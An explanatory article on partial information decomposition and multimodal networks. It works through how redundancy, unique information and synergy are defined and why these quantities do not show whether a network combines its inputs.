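# Synergistic and unique information across modalities: telling whether a network combines its inputs or processes each separately

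## What do redundant, unique and synergistic information mean?

A multimodal network is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as an image and a question about it, or video and sound. It may combine its inputs, so that what it draws from the image depends on the question, or it may process each input separately and add up the results. Researchers study the difference with partial information decomposition (PID), a method from information theory. PID splits the information that two inputs carry about an answer into a redundant part, which each input supplies on its own, a unique part for each input, which only that input supplies, and a synergistic part, which is available only from both inputs together. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced the method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, with fields such as neuroscience and genetics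 in mind. Its use on multimodal networks is more recent.

Suppose two networks answer questions about photographs of fruit. When a user asks for the colour of the banana, network A locates the banana in the photograph and reads off its colour. Network B computes one score for each colour from the question alone and another from the photograph alone, then answers with the colour that has the highest total. The word "banana" raises the score for yellow, and so does a lot of yellow in the photograph. This is an additive combination, a function of one input plus a function of the other. Since most bananas in most photographs are yellow, both networks might get 90 questions out of 100 right. They would give different answers for a green banana in front of a yellow wall, but an ordinary test set contains few such photographs.

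Accuracy cannot distinguish the two networks, because both ways of computing produce the right answers. This happens with real models too. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, took trained models for seven image-and-text classification tasks and removed the interactions from their predictions, so that the effect of one input on the score no longer depended on the other. In many cases performance dropped little or not at all, even where a model capable of using interactions had beaten simpler ones. A better score therefore didn't prove that the model had combined its inputs. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, similarly object that accuracy, when used to evaluate language models that also take images as input, reflects the outcome of a prediction but not the process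 behind it.

### Entropy and mutual information

The decomposition builds on older quantities. The entropy of a variable Y measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log2 (1/p(y))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between a source X1 and a target Y is the amount of uncertainty about Y that knowledge of X1 removes:

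I(X1;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X1)

Here H(Y|X1) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows X1, averaged over the values X1 can take. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows the other source, X2:

I(X1;Y|X2) = H(Y|X2) − H(Y|X1,X2)

Suppose the task is to tell whether the person in a short video clip is speaking. The picture, X1, shows the lips either moving or still, and the soundtrack, X2, either contains speech or doesn't. Each possibility occurs half the time, independently of the other source. The right answer, Y, is "yes" only if the lips move and there is speech, which makes Y the logical AND of two fair bits. The answer is then "yes" for a quarter of clips, and its entropy is H(Y) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits.

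Someone who watches the clip without sound sees still lips half the time, and the answer is then "no", with 0 bits of uncertainty. The other half of the time, the answer depends on the soundtrack and is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average is 0.5 bits, so I(X1;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. By symmetry, the soundtrack alone also gives 0.311 bits. Someone who has already heard the soundtrack has 0.5 bits of uncertainty left, and the picture removes all of it, so I(X1;Y|X2) = 0.5 bits. The picture therefore gives more information to someone who has heard the soundtrack than to someone who hasn't. Together, the picture and soundtrack determine the answer, so I(X1,X2;Y) is the full 0.811 bits.

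### Four parts and three independent equations

We can't tell from these totals whether the 0.311 bits from the picture and the 0.311 bits from the soundtrack are the same information. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between synergy and redundancy with two letters. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither is useful alone, and the two are synergistic. If both letters contain the same message in plain text, they are redundant. Classical information theory has no separate quantities for synergy and redundancy.

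PID supplies them by writing the total as a sum of redundancy R, unique information U1 and U2, and synergy S. The parts have to agree with the classical quantities:

- R + U1 = I(X1;Y)
- R + U2 = I(X2;Y)
- U1 + S = I(X1;Y|X2)
- R + U1 + U2 + S = I(X1,X2;Y)

On its own, a source provides the information it shares with the other source plus its unique information. Someone who knows X2 already has the shared part, so X1 adds only its unique part and the part that needs both sources. Conditional mutual information, I(X1;Y|X2), therefore includes both unique information and synergy. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, point out that earlier work on learning from several views of the same data had defined this quantity as the unique information in X1. Under that definition, the encrypted letter would uniquely contain the whole message, although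 nobody could read it without the other letter.

Four equations for four unknowns look like enough, but the conditional one follows from the rest. By the chain rule of mutual information, I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X2;Y) + I(X1;Y|X2), so taking R + U2 away from the total leaves U1 + S automatically. Only three equations are independent, and as Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Information*, observed, three linear equations do not determine four quantities. Someone has to define one of the parts separately. If that part is redundancy, the others follow:

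- U1 = I(X1;Y) − R
- U2 = I(X2;Y) − R
- S = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y) + R

Each extra bit of redundancy (R) reduces each unique part by one bit and increases synergy (S) by one bit. For the clip of the speaking person, S = 0.189 + R. If no part can be negative, R can be anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits, and S from 0.189 to 0.5 bits. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) starts from the same range for the synergy of the same AND function and describes the exact decomposition as uncertain. The Bertschinger definition of 2014, which Liang and colleagues adopted for machine learning, gives R = 0.311 bits, S = 0.5 bits and no unique information. It is one of at least 19 approaches that Liardi and colleagues count, and the field has not agreed on which is best.

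### Four cases with fair bits

Some cases are simple enough to settle by intuition. In the table, X1 is a photograph that shows a cat or a dog with equal probability, and X2 is a caption that also takes one of two equally likely values. The two sources are independent except where they are identical. All amounts are in bits.

| Relation | Caption and target | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | R | U1 | U2 | S |
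|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = X2 = Y | The caption names the animal in the photograph; Y is the animal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = X1 | The caption gives an unrelated fact; Y is the animal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = (X1, X2) | The caption gives the animal's age, young or old; Y is animal and age | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = X1 XOR X2 | The caption names a cat or a dog at random; Y is whether photograph and caption disagree | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

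XOR, or "exclusive or", equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and is the standard example of synergy. Someone who sees only the photograph of a dog has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the caption disagrees with it, and so does someone who reads only the caption. Someone who sees both knows whether they disagree.

The equations alone determine three of these rows, provided that no part is negative. Where the sources are identical, S = 1 − 1 − 1 + R, so R must be 1 to keep S from being negative. Where Y copies the photograph, and in the XOR case, at least one source has no information about Y to share, so R must be 0. In the row with animal and age, S = R and U1 = U2 = 1 − R, so both R = 0 and R = 1 satisfy the equations. The table uses R = 0, as most people would expect for two unrelated facts, but the measure in Williams and Beer's original paper gives one bit of redundancy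 and one bit of synergy, a result Griffith and Koch called "palpably strange".

### Why one number is not enough

Long before PID, researchers had a single number for how two sources relate to a target. It goes by the names interaction information and co-information, and in terms of the four parts it works out as

I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y) = R − S

The two separate terms count R twice and the joint term subtracts it once. The unique parts cancel, and S enters only through the joint term, leaving R − S. Williams and Beer, among others, use the opposite sign, so that a positive value means that synergy exceeds redundancy. This quantity has the advantage of needing no definition of redundancy. For the clip of the speaking person it is 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.811 = −0.189 bits, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits whichever definition one uses.

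When redundancy and synergy are both present, they can cancel out in interaction information. Griffith and Koch give an example that combines a redundant bit with an XOR bit. In a multimodal version, picture and sound both reveal which of two people is speaking. The picture also shows a smile or a frown, and the voice is cheerful or gloomy, each at random. The target Y records who is speaking and whether face and voice match. Each source alone gives 1 bit about Y, the speaker's identity, and together they give 2 bits. Interaction information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, even though there is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) reports this same split both for the measure it proposes and for Williams and Beer's.

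The animal and its age also give totals of 1, 1 and 2 bits, but in that example all the information is intuitively unique. A formula that uses only the three mutual informations therefore can't distinguish two unrelated facts from a mix of shared and joint information. A definition of redundancy has to use more of the probability distribution than these three values.

When redundancy and synergy are unequal, they cancel only partly, and their difference shows only the larger one. In one of Williams and Beer's examples, the sources have 0.585 bits of redundancy and 0.333 bits of synergy by their measure, so the difference shows only the redundancy. With three sources, as when a model receives video, sound and text, even the sign of interaction information doesn't reliably distinguish synergy from redundancy. In Williams and Beer's examples, it is +1 bit both for a target that depends on the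 parity of three bits, which is pure synergy, and for a target that all three sources copy, which is pure redundancy.

### The label, the model's answer and the hidden states

The arithmetic above works for any target Y and any pair of sources, so a decomposition can be evidence of different things depending on which variables a researcher chooses.

If Y is the true label in a dataset, the four parts describe the task. Liang and colleagues treat interactions in this sense as properties of the data that exist before anyone trains a model. Deciding whether a photograph and a caption disagree involves one bit of synergy, regardless of which network is later used for the task or how well that network performs.

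If the model's own answer replaces the label, the parts describe the model's behaviour. Liang and colleagues also did this, running trained models on held-out examples and decomposing the predictions. The values were consistently higher than those for the labels. This may be partly because labels contain noise that no input predicts, whereas a network's output usually depends only on its inputs. Xiu and colleagues apply the idea to large vision-language models, using the probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice options. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers. A network that answered "match" exactly when photograph and caption disagreed would have one bit of synergy and an accuracy of zero.

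The decomposition depends on the dataset as well as the model. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a distribution obtained by multiplying how often each pair of inputs occurs in the data by the model's probability of each answer to that pair. If every caption in the data names the animal in its photograph, a network that reads only photographs and a network that reads only captions will both show one bit of redundancy, and the decomposition cannot distinguish them. Synergy in the answers is a property of this distribution, whereas an interaction in the network's scores is a property of the function the network computes.

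A decomposition of a network's hidden states, the vectors it computes between input and output, describes its internal representation. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) applies one at each layer of a vision-language model. X1 is the average of the states at the image's positions and X2 is the average of those at the question's positions, so the sources are no longer the raw image and question. Layers of such a model pass information between positions, so by the later layers the states at the question's positions may hold a good deal that came from the image. "Language-unique" information in a late layer is therefore information located at the question's positions, wherever it came from originally.

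The amount of synergy can differ for a single network depending on whether we measure the inputs' information about the correct label, their information about the network's answer, or the internal states' information about the label. Suppose a network must judge whether a photograph and its caption match, but it ignores the photograph and answers "match" whenever the caption reads "dog". The photograph and caption together carry one bit of synergistic information about the label. The caption carries one bit of unique information about the network's answer, which has no synergy and is right half the time. If the states at the image's positions still record which animal the photograph shows, then those states and the caption's states together carry one bit of synergistic information about the label, although the network never uses it to answer.

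## Why do definitions of the split disagree?

Researchers who agree on the sources and the target can still get different amounts of synergy from the same data. Mutual information alone doesn't determine all four parts of the split, so one part has to be defined separately, and each definition is based on a different idea of what it means for two sources to share information.

### Williams and Beer's measure

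Williams and Beer start from how much a source tells us about one particular outcome of the target, which they call specific information:

I(Y=y;X1) = Σ p(x1|y) [log2 (1/p(y)) − log2 (1/p(y|x1))]

The sum runs over the values of X1. The term log2 (1/p(y)) is the surprise of the outcome y, which is large for rare outcomes, so specific information is the average drop in surprise for someone who knows X1. Their measure of redundancy, I_min, takes the smaller of the two sources' values for each outcome and averages the results:

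I_min = Σ p(y) min[I(Y=y;X1), I(Y=y;X2)]

In a multimodal version of one of Williams and Beer's examples, a clip contains a flash, a beep or neither, each with probability 1/3, and the task is to say which. The picture shows whether there was a flash, and the soundtrack whether there was a beep. If there was a flash, someone watching the picture knows the answer, so the surprise drops by the full log2 3 = 1.585 bits. Someone listening to the silent soundtrack can only rule out a beep, so the surprise drops by 0.585 bits. The two values swap for a beep, and both are 0.585 bits for a clip with neither event. The smaller value is always 0.585 bits, so that is the redundancy. Each source alone gives 0.918 bits and both together give 1.585 bits, which leaves 0.333 bits unique to each source and 0.333 bits of synergy. Williams and Beer attribute the synergy to the clips with neither event, which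 only someone with both sources can identify.

The measure looks much less sensible when the target is a copy of both sources, Y = (X1,X2). In the earlier example of a photograph that shows an animal and a caption that gives its age, Y has four equally likely outcomes. The photograph always rules out two of them, so it gives 1 bit about each outcome, and so does the caption. The smaller value is therefore 1 bit for every outcome, so I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy between two independent bits. But the photograph rules out the outcomes with the wrong animal, and the caption rules out those with the wrong age. Harder, Salge and Polani objected in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* that I_min compares how much information the sources give and ignores whether it is the same information.

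They proposed what is now called the identity property to prevent this. It requires that when Y = (X1,X2), the redundancy equals I(X1;X2), the information the sources have about each other. A weaker version, independent identity, only requires the redundancy to be zero for the same Y when the two sources are independent.

Liardi and colleagues question even the weaker version. They point out that we can rename the four outcomes A, B, C and D without changing any probability. Nothing in the target then marks one half of it as belonging to the photograph, which weakens the intuition that the sources provide separate facts.

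### The Bertschinger definition

Multimodal research mostly uses a definition that starts from unique information instead of redundancy. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues argue in *Quantifying unique information* (2013; journal version 2014) that unique information must be useful in some situation. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains the idea with Alice, who can see one source and must be able to prove that it contains something the other source doesn't.

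Alice can prove she has unique information by winning bets. A bet is a decision problem, which consists of a set of possible actions and a reward that depends on the action and the true value of Y. An agent sees one source and picks the action with the highest expected reward. X1 has unique information relative to X2 if, in at least one decision problem, an agent who sees X1 gets a higher average reward than an agent who sees X2. In the flash-and-beep task, the viewer bets better on flashes and the listener bets better on beeps, so both sources have unique information.

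The two agents never pool what they see, so how much each can earn depends only on how its own source relates to Y, not on which pictures occur with which soundtracks. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that unique information should depend only on the two pair distributions, p(x1,y) and p(x2,y). Since R = I(X1;Y) − U1, redundancy also depends only on these distributions, and only synergy can depend on how the sources occur together.

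Now take the set Δ of all joint distributions q(x1,x2,y) with the same pair distributions as the real data:

q(x1,y) = p(x1,y) and q(x2,y) = p(x2,y) for all values

One way to picture Δ is to take all clips with the same answer and re-pair their pictures and soundtracks. This preserves the relation between picture and answer and the relation between soundtrack and answer, but it changes how much the two sources tell us jointly. The definition looks for the pairing with the least joint information and counts as synergy whatever the real data contain beyond that:

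- S = I(X1,X2;Y) − min I_q(X1,X2;Y)
- U1 = min I_q(X1;Y|X2)
- U2 = min I_q(X2;Y|X1)
- R = max [I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I_q(X1,X2;Y)]

Each minimum or maximum is over all q in Δ, and the subscript means that we calculate the information under q. The same q solves all four problems, so we only need to solve one. The problem is also convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. However, images and sound have far too many possible values to search this way without an estimator.

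Bertschinger and colleagues justify taking the minimum with a second assumption, that the two pair distributions alone should not be enough to tell whether synergy is present. Every set Δ must then contain at least one distribution with no synergy, and their definition is the only non-negative one that satisfies both assumptions. They also prove that, without the second assumption, any other continuous, non-negative definition that uses only the pair distributions for unique information gives at least as much redundancy and synergy as theirs, and at most as much unique information.

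I_min belongs to this family, so it always gives at least as much synergy as the Bertschinger definition, and sometimes more. In the flash-and-beep task, the answer determines both what the picture shows and what the soundtrack contains. Swapping soundtracks between clips with the same answer therefore changes nothing, so Δ contains only the real distribution and the synergy is zero. The Bertschinger definition gives 0.252 bits of redundancy and 0.667 bits unique to each source. For the animal and its age, it gives 1 bit unique to each source and no redundancy or synergy, as the identity property requires.

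### The AND gate step by step

For the clip of the possibly speaking person, picture and soundtrack together give 0.811 bits, and each alone gives 0.311 bits. To find the split, we first need the set Δ. All "yes" clips have moving lips and speech, so re-pairing can't change them. For the "no" clips there is one free number, t, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/4:

| Picture | Soundtrack | Answer | Real data | General q | q at t = 1/4 |
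|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | Silent | No | 1/4 | 1/4 + t | 1/2 |
| Still | Speech | No | 1/4 | 1/4 − t | 0 |
| Moving | Silent | No | 1/4 | 1/4 − t | 0 |
| Moving | Speech | No | 0 | t | 1/4 |
| Moving | Speech | Yes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In every column, the lips are still in half of the clips, and the answer for those clips is always "no". The lips move in the other half, where each answer is equally common. The same pattern holds for silence and speech, so the pair distributions are unchanged.

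In the real data, someone with both sources always knows the answer. As t grows, more "no" clips look and sound exactly like "yes" clips, and the uncertainty that remains with both sources rises. It is highest at t = 1/4. Half of all clips then have moving lips and speech, and half of those are "yes" clips, which leaves 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits. The least joint information is therefore 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and the parts follow:

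- S = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits
- R = 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.311 bits
- U1 = U2 = 0.311 − 0.311 = 0 bits

The zeros make sense because at t = 1/4 the lips move exactly when there is speech, so neither source adds anything to the other. The picture and the soundtrack also have identical pair distributions with the answer, so the viewer can't do better than the listener on any bet about it. Any definition based on those pair distributions must therefore give zero unique information here, and I_min produces the same four numbers.

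### Can independent inputs share information?

In the real clips, lip movement and speech are independent, so many people find it odd that they have 0.311 bits of redundancy. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, defend this figure by pointing to the clips in which the lips are still and the soundtrack is silent. The viewer and the listener can both deduce that the answer is "no", so they share knowledge about the answer even though neither knows anything about the other's source. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from the way the target depends on the sources, whereas source redundancy comes from correlation between the sources.

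More strangely, adding detail to the target can remove redundancy. Suppose the target records the lips and the soundtrack as well as the answer. This target is a relabelling of (X1,X2), so the identity property sets the redundancy to zero. The two sources share 0.311 bits about the answer but nothing about a target that includes the answer. Rauh and colleagues describe this as shared information turning into unique information when the target grows. The more detailed target allows bets on the lips alone, and the viewer wins those bets.

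Critics also say that the definition inflates the correlation between the sources, as Liardi and colleagues report. In the pairing that solves the problem, shown in the last column of the table, picture and soundtrack are perfectly correlated, although they are independent in the data. Ince, who proposed a rival measure, considered the betting setup too restrictive and described broader games in which unique information depends on more than the two pairs.

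A definition has to use more than the pairs to give the AND gate less redundancy, since all definitions that use only the pairs agree on 0.311 bits. A measure by Goodwell and Kumar, for instance, gives no redundancy to uncorrelated sources. Each source's 0.311 bits then become unique, and the synergy falls from 0.5 to 0.189 bits. Whether a definition allows independent inputs to share information can therefore change the AND gate's synergy by a factor of more than two.

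### The "smaller of the two" rule for Gaussian variables

For some continuous variables, the definitions based on pairs all agree. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, considers sources and a target that are jointly Gaussian, where the target is a single number and each source can be a number or a vector. Barrett proves that every non-negative decomposition in which redundancy and unique information depend only on the pair distributions then reduces to one rule:

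R = min[I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)]

One can always choose a correlation between the sources under which the weaker one adds no information once the stronger one is known. Together they then carry only as much information as the stronger source alone, and the Bertschinger definition counts any information the actual sources jointly carry above that level as synergy.

With three single numbers, let a be the correlation of X1 with the target, c the larger correlation of X2 with the target, and b the correlation between the sources. In bits:

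- R = ½ log2 [1/(1 − a²)]
- U1 = 0
- U2 = ½ log2 [(1 − a²)/(1 − c²)]
- S = ½ log2 [(1 − b²)(1 − c²)/(1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc)]

For a = 0.5, c = 0.7 and independent sources (b = 0), X1 gives 0.208 bits, X2 gives 0.486 bits, and X1 and X2 together give 0.972 bits. The split is R = 0.208, U1 = 0, U2 = 0.278 and S = 0.486. Changing the correlation between the sources would change the synergy but not the redundancy, because b appears only in the last formula.

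Under this rule, only the source with more information in total can have unique information. If a researcher applies the rule to video and sound and finds no unique information in the sound, then the sound gives no more information in total than the video, but it may still contain information that the video lacks.

Barrett's proof does not extend to targets made up of several numbers, but the rule has become popular well beyond the case he proved. Liardi and colleagues note that it shares the flaw of I_min, because it compares only amounts of information. For the animal and its age, it gives min[1,1] = 1 bit of redundancy.

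### Three or more sources

With video, sound and text as three sources, some information might be available either from the video alone or from the sound and text together. Williams and Beer's framework gives every such possibility its own part, which makes 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) compares these counts with the number of equations that mutual information supplies, which is 2^n − 1 for n sources, or 3, 7 and 15. A definition therefore has to settle one unknown for two sources, 11 for three and 151 for four.

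Williams and Beer required three things of any redundancy measure, which researchers now call the Williams–Beer axioms:

- Symmetry: the order of the sources makes no difference.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target.
- Monotonicity: adding a source can't increase redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source contains one that is already there.

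Rauh and colleagues proved that no measure for three sources can satisfy these axioms together with the identity property and local positivity, the requirement that no part is negative. Their counterexample uses two independent bits and their XOR. In a multimodal version, a photograph shows a cat or a dog, a caption names either animal at random, and a voice says whether the photograph and caption disagree. The target consists of all three facts.

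Any two of these sources determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits, and each source gives 1 bit about it. Any two sources are also independent, and the target is a relabelling of any pair, so the identity property implies that no two sources share information about the target. The three sources would then provide 3 bits in total without overlap, but the target contains only 2, so at least one part has to be negative.

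Matthias and colleagues tightened this result. They prove that the following three properties clash for every number of sources from three upwards:

- local positivity
- independent identity
- re-encoding invariance, which means that relabelling the values of a source or the target leaves all parts unchanged

The earlier proof used re-encoding invariance without saying so, and the inequality in the monotonicity axiom is unnecessary. Any two of the three properties can hold together. For example, I_min works for any number of sources because it does not satisfy independent identity. With only two sources, the Bertschinger definition satisfies all three properties. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) similarly offers explicit formulas for two sources but concludes that Williams and Beer's framework is inconsistent for three or more. It proposes separate measures of unique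 and synergistic information instead.

Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, ranks sources by the same kind of betting as the Bertschinger definition. Redundancy is the information in the most informative source one could construct that is no more useful than any of the actual sources, for any bet. Union information is the information in the least informative source that is at least as useful as each of them, and synergy is the total information minus the union. Kolchinsky drops the assumption that union and redundancy must add up to I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y), as they would for overlapping areas in a diagram. For two sources, the union and synergy are the same as under the Bertschinger definition, but the redundancy can differ. Matthias and colleagues object that the parts then no longer add up to the mutual information. They argue that if the "redundant"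 and "unique" parts don't sum to what a source provides, at least one of them is misnamed.

Researchers who want to keep the Bertschinger definition can group several modalities into two sources, such as text in one and video with sound in the other, but the result then depends on the grouping. For example, the task of saying whether a photograph and its caption disagree has 1 bit of synergy. Printing the caption onto the photograph makes that bit unique to the photograph, which is then enough to do the task alone.

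### A clash with only two sources

The Bertschinger definition also has a limitation with two sources. Mutual information obeys a chain rule: the information a source provides about a two-part target equals the information it provides about the first part, plus the information it provides about the second part once the first is known. A target chain rule would require the same of redundancy. Matthias and colleagues prove that no definition, including this one, can satisfy local positivity, re-encoding invariance and the target chain rule together with two or more sources.

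Their proof calculates the same redundancy in two ways. The sources are the photograph and the random caption, and the target is the animal in the photograph together with whether the caption disagrees. The first calculation starts with the animal. The caption gives no information about it, so the sources share 0 bits. Once we know the animal, the photograph adds nothing, so the sources again share 0 bits and the total redundancy is 0. The second calculation starts with the disagreement. Neither source alone gives any information about it, so they share 0 bits. But once we know whether the caption disagrees, either source is enough to identify the animal, so they share 1 bit, and the total redundancy for the same target is now 1 bit.

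Neither the Bertschinger definition nor I_min satisfies the chain rule. So when a model answers in several words, a researcher can't calculate the redundancy or synergy for each word, given the words before it, and add up the results. Liardi and colleagues checked 20 properties for compatibility and found that, for two sources, a measure that satisfies the Williams–Beer axioms has to give up only the chain rule. No existing measure has all the other properties. The Bertschinger definition comes closest, with 16 of the properties on their list.

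Other researchers keep the chain rule and accept negative parts. The shared-exclusions measure by Makkeh and colleagues defines redundancy through what two observers both know. Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the caption says "dog". The viewer and the reader both know that at least one of the two sources indicates a dog. This leaves three equally likely combinations, and the photograph and caption agree in only one of them. The shared knowledge is misleading because it lowers the probability that they agree, which they in fact do, from 1/2 to 1/3. The redundancy is therefore log2 (2/3) = −0.585 bits. Matthias and colleagues consider this a coherent reading, but place the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a measure with negative parts.

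The negative redundancy also lowers the synergy. For XOR, S = 1 − 0 − 0 + R, so the shared-exclusions measure gives 0.415 bits of synergy instead of the usual 1 bit.

### Which synergy figures can we compare?

A reported amount of synergy means little unless we know which definition produced it. The table gives the synergy of four tasks in bits. The second column shows the values possible under any definition in which no part is negative.

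| Task | Possible range | I_min | Bertschinger | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do photograph and caption disagree? (XOR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Is the person speaking? (AND) | 0.189 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| Flash, beep or neither? | 0 to 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.138 |
| Which animal, and how old? | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.415 |

Even the order of the tasks by synergy depends on the definition. The task of naming the animal and its age has twice as much synergy as the speaking task under I_min, but none under the Bertschinger definition. Under the shared-exclusions measure, it has the same amount as the XOR task. A finding that one dataset or model has more synergy than another is therefore worth checking under a second definition.

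Sometimes the three mutual informations are enough to answer this. Matthias and colleagues show that without negative parts, redundancy can't exceed the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y), and can't be less than their sum minus the joint information. Synergy must then lie between

max[0, I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y)] and I(X1,X2;Y) − max[I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)]

Every definition without negative parts ranks two tasks the same way if their synergy ranges don't overlap, as with XOR and AND. When the ranges overlap, the ranking may depend on the definition, and checking this requires recalculating the synergy under another one.

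## Does synergy show that a network combines its inputs?

Synergy alone doesn't show that a network combines its inputs. A network can compute some highly synergistic answers by adding two separate scores, and a network that multiplies its inputs can show zero synergy. Choosing one definition of synergy doesn't solve this problem. The amounts below use the Bertschinger definition unless stated otherwise.

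### A plain sum with one bit of synergy

Suppose a machine has a warning light and a siren, each on half the time, independently of the other. In a video clip, the picture shows whether the light is on and the soundtrack whether the siren is on. The task is to count how many of the two are on. A network can do this with two parts that never exchange information. One part outputs X1, which is 1 if the light is on and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs X2, which is 1 if the siren is on and 0 otherwise. The network then adds them to get the count, Y = X1 + X2.

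The count is 0 in a quarter of clips, 1 in half of them and 2 in a quarter, so H(Y) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Someone who sees that the light is on knows that the count is 1 or 2, with equal probability. If the light is off, the count is 0 or 1. Either way, 1 bit of uncertainty remains:

- I(X1;Y) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits
- I(X2;Y) = 0.5 bits, by symmetry
- I(X1,X2;Y) = 1.5 bits

The light and the siren have the same joint distribution with the count, so neither has unique information, and the redundancy is R = 0.5 bits. The synergy is S = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. Two thirds of the information is therefore synergistic, although the function is a plain sum.

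The synergy arises because the siren acts as noise for someone who can only see the light. Someone who has heard the soundtrack can turn "the light is on" into an exact count, so the picture gives that person a full bit instead of half a bit. Any process that produced the same counts would show the same synergy, whether or not it involved an interaction.

Some other definitions give less synergy, but not zero. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (Kolchinsky, 2019) lists the redundancy of this sum under several measures. The redundancy is 0.5 bits under Williams and Beer's measure and the Bertschinger definition, and 0 under three others. Since S = 0.5 + R, the synergy is 0.5 bits when the redundancy is 0, and it can't be smaller under any definition that doesn't allow negative parts.

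The same is true of continuous variables. If two sources and a target are jointly Gaussian, the target is a weighted sum of the sources plus independent noise. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the sources are independent and have correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 with the target, the target is 0.5·X1 + 0.7·X2 plus noise, and there are 0.486 bits of synergy. So researchers who fit a Gaussian model and report synergy have measured it in a model that can't contain an interaction.

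### Which tasks can separate scores solve?

In the clip of the possibly speaking person, the answer is the logical AND of moving lips and speech, and the two inputs have 0.5 bits of synergy about it. A network can solve this task with an additive score, by giving one point for moving lips and one for speech, then answering "yes" if the total is above 1.5.

No such score exists for XOR, as when a network has to say whether a photograph and a caption disagree. Suppose the score were additive, f(x1,x2) = g(x1) + h(x2). Then both of these sums would contain the same four terms:

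f(0,0) + f(1,1) = g(0) + h(0) + g(1) + h(1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0)

XOR requires f(0,1) and f(1,0) to be above the threshold and f(0,0) and f(1,1) to be below it, so f(0,1) + f(1,0) can't equal f(0,0) + f(1,1).

XOR has 1 bit of synergy, the same as the count of the alarms, so we can't tell from the amount of synergy whether a task requires an interaction.

Hessel and Lee point out that an additive score can solve 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two bits. The exceptions are XOR and its opposite, XNOR. In a larger task with yes-or-no questions about photographs, each question has a set of photographs for which the answer is "yes". An additive score can solve the task exactly when, for any two questions, one of these sets contains the other. "Is there a dog?" and "Is there an animal?" meet this condition because every photograph with a dog also has an animal. "Is there a dog?" and "Is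 there a cat?" do not, because a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat need opposite answers to the two questions, as in XOR.

Nested sets become rare as the number of features grows. With two binary features per modality, Hessel and Lee found functions that look complicated but are additive. With three features per modality, they sampled over five million random logical circuits, and no additive score could fit any of them perfectly. This suggests that most complicated rules require an interaction, although a network may get most answers right without one.

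Synergy does prove an interaction in one special case, where the network's answers contain information about the inputs and all of it is synergistic. Suppose a network answers "yes" when its score is above a threshold, and neither input alone gives any information about its answers. Then X1 has the same distribution for both answers, so g(X1) has the same average for both, and so does h(X2). An additive score g(X1) + h(X2) would therefore have the same average for both answers. But the average for "yes" must be higher, because only the "yes" scores are above the threshold, so the score can't be additive. The argument also works for more than two answers if we use the difference between two answers' scores. In practice, though, one input alone usually gives some information about the answer.

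### Multiplication without synergy

A network can also have an interaction without showing any synergy. Suppose a network multiplies its inputs, so that it outputs 1 only if the light and the siren are both on. This function has an interaction, since f(0,0) + f(1,1) = 1 but f(0,1) + f(1,0) = 0. The table shows how the decomposition of its output, in bits, changes with the data.

| Light and siren in the data | I(X1,X2;Y) | R | U1 | U2 | S |
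|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always both on or both off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always exactly one of them on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, a single switch might control both alarms, so the network receives two copies of one bit. Its output equals that bit, because 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1. A network that used only the light would give the same outputs and have the same decomposition. In the last row, the output is always 0, so there is no information to decompose.

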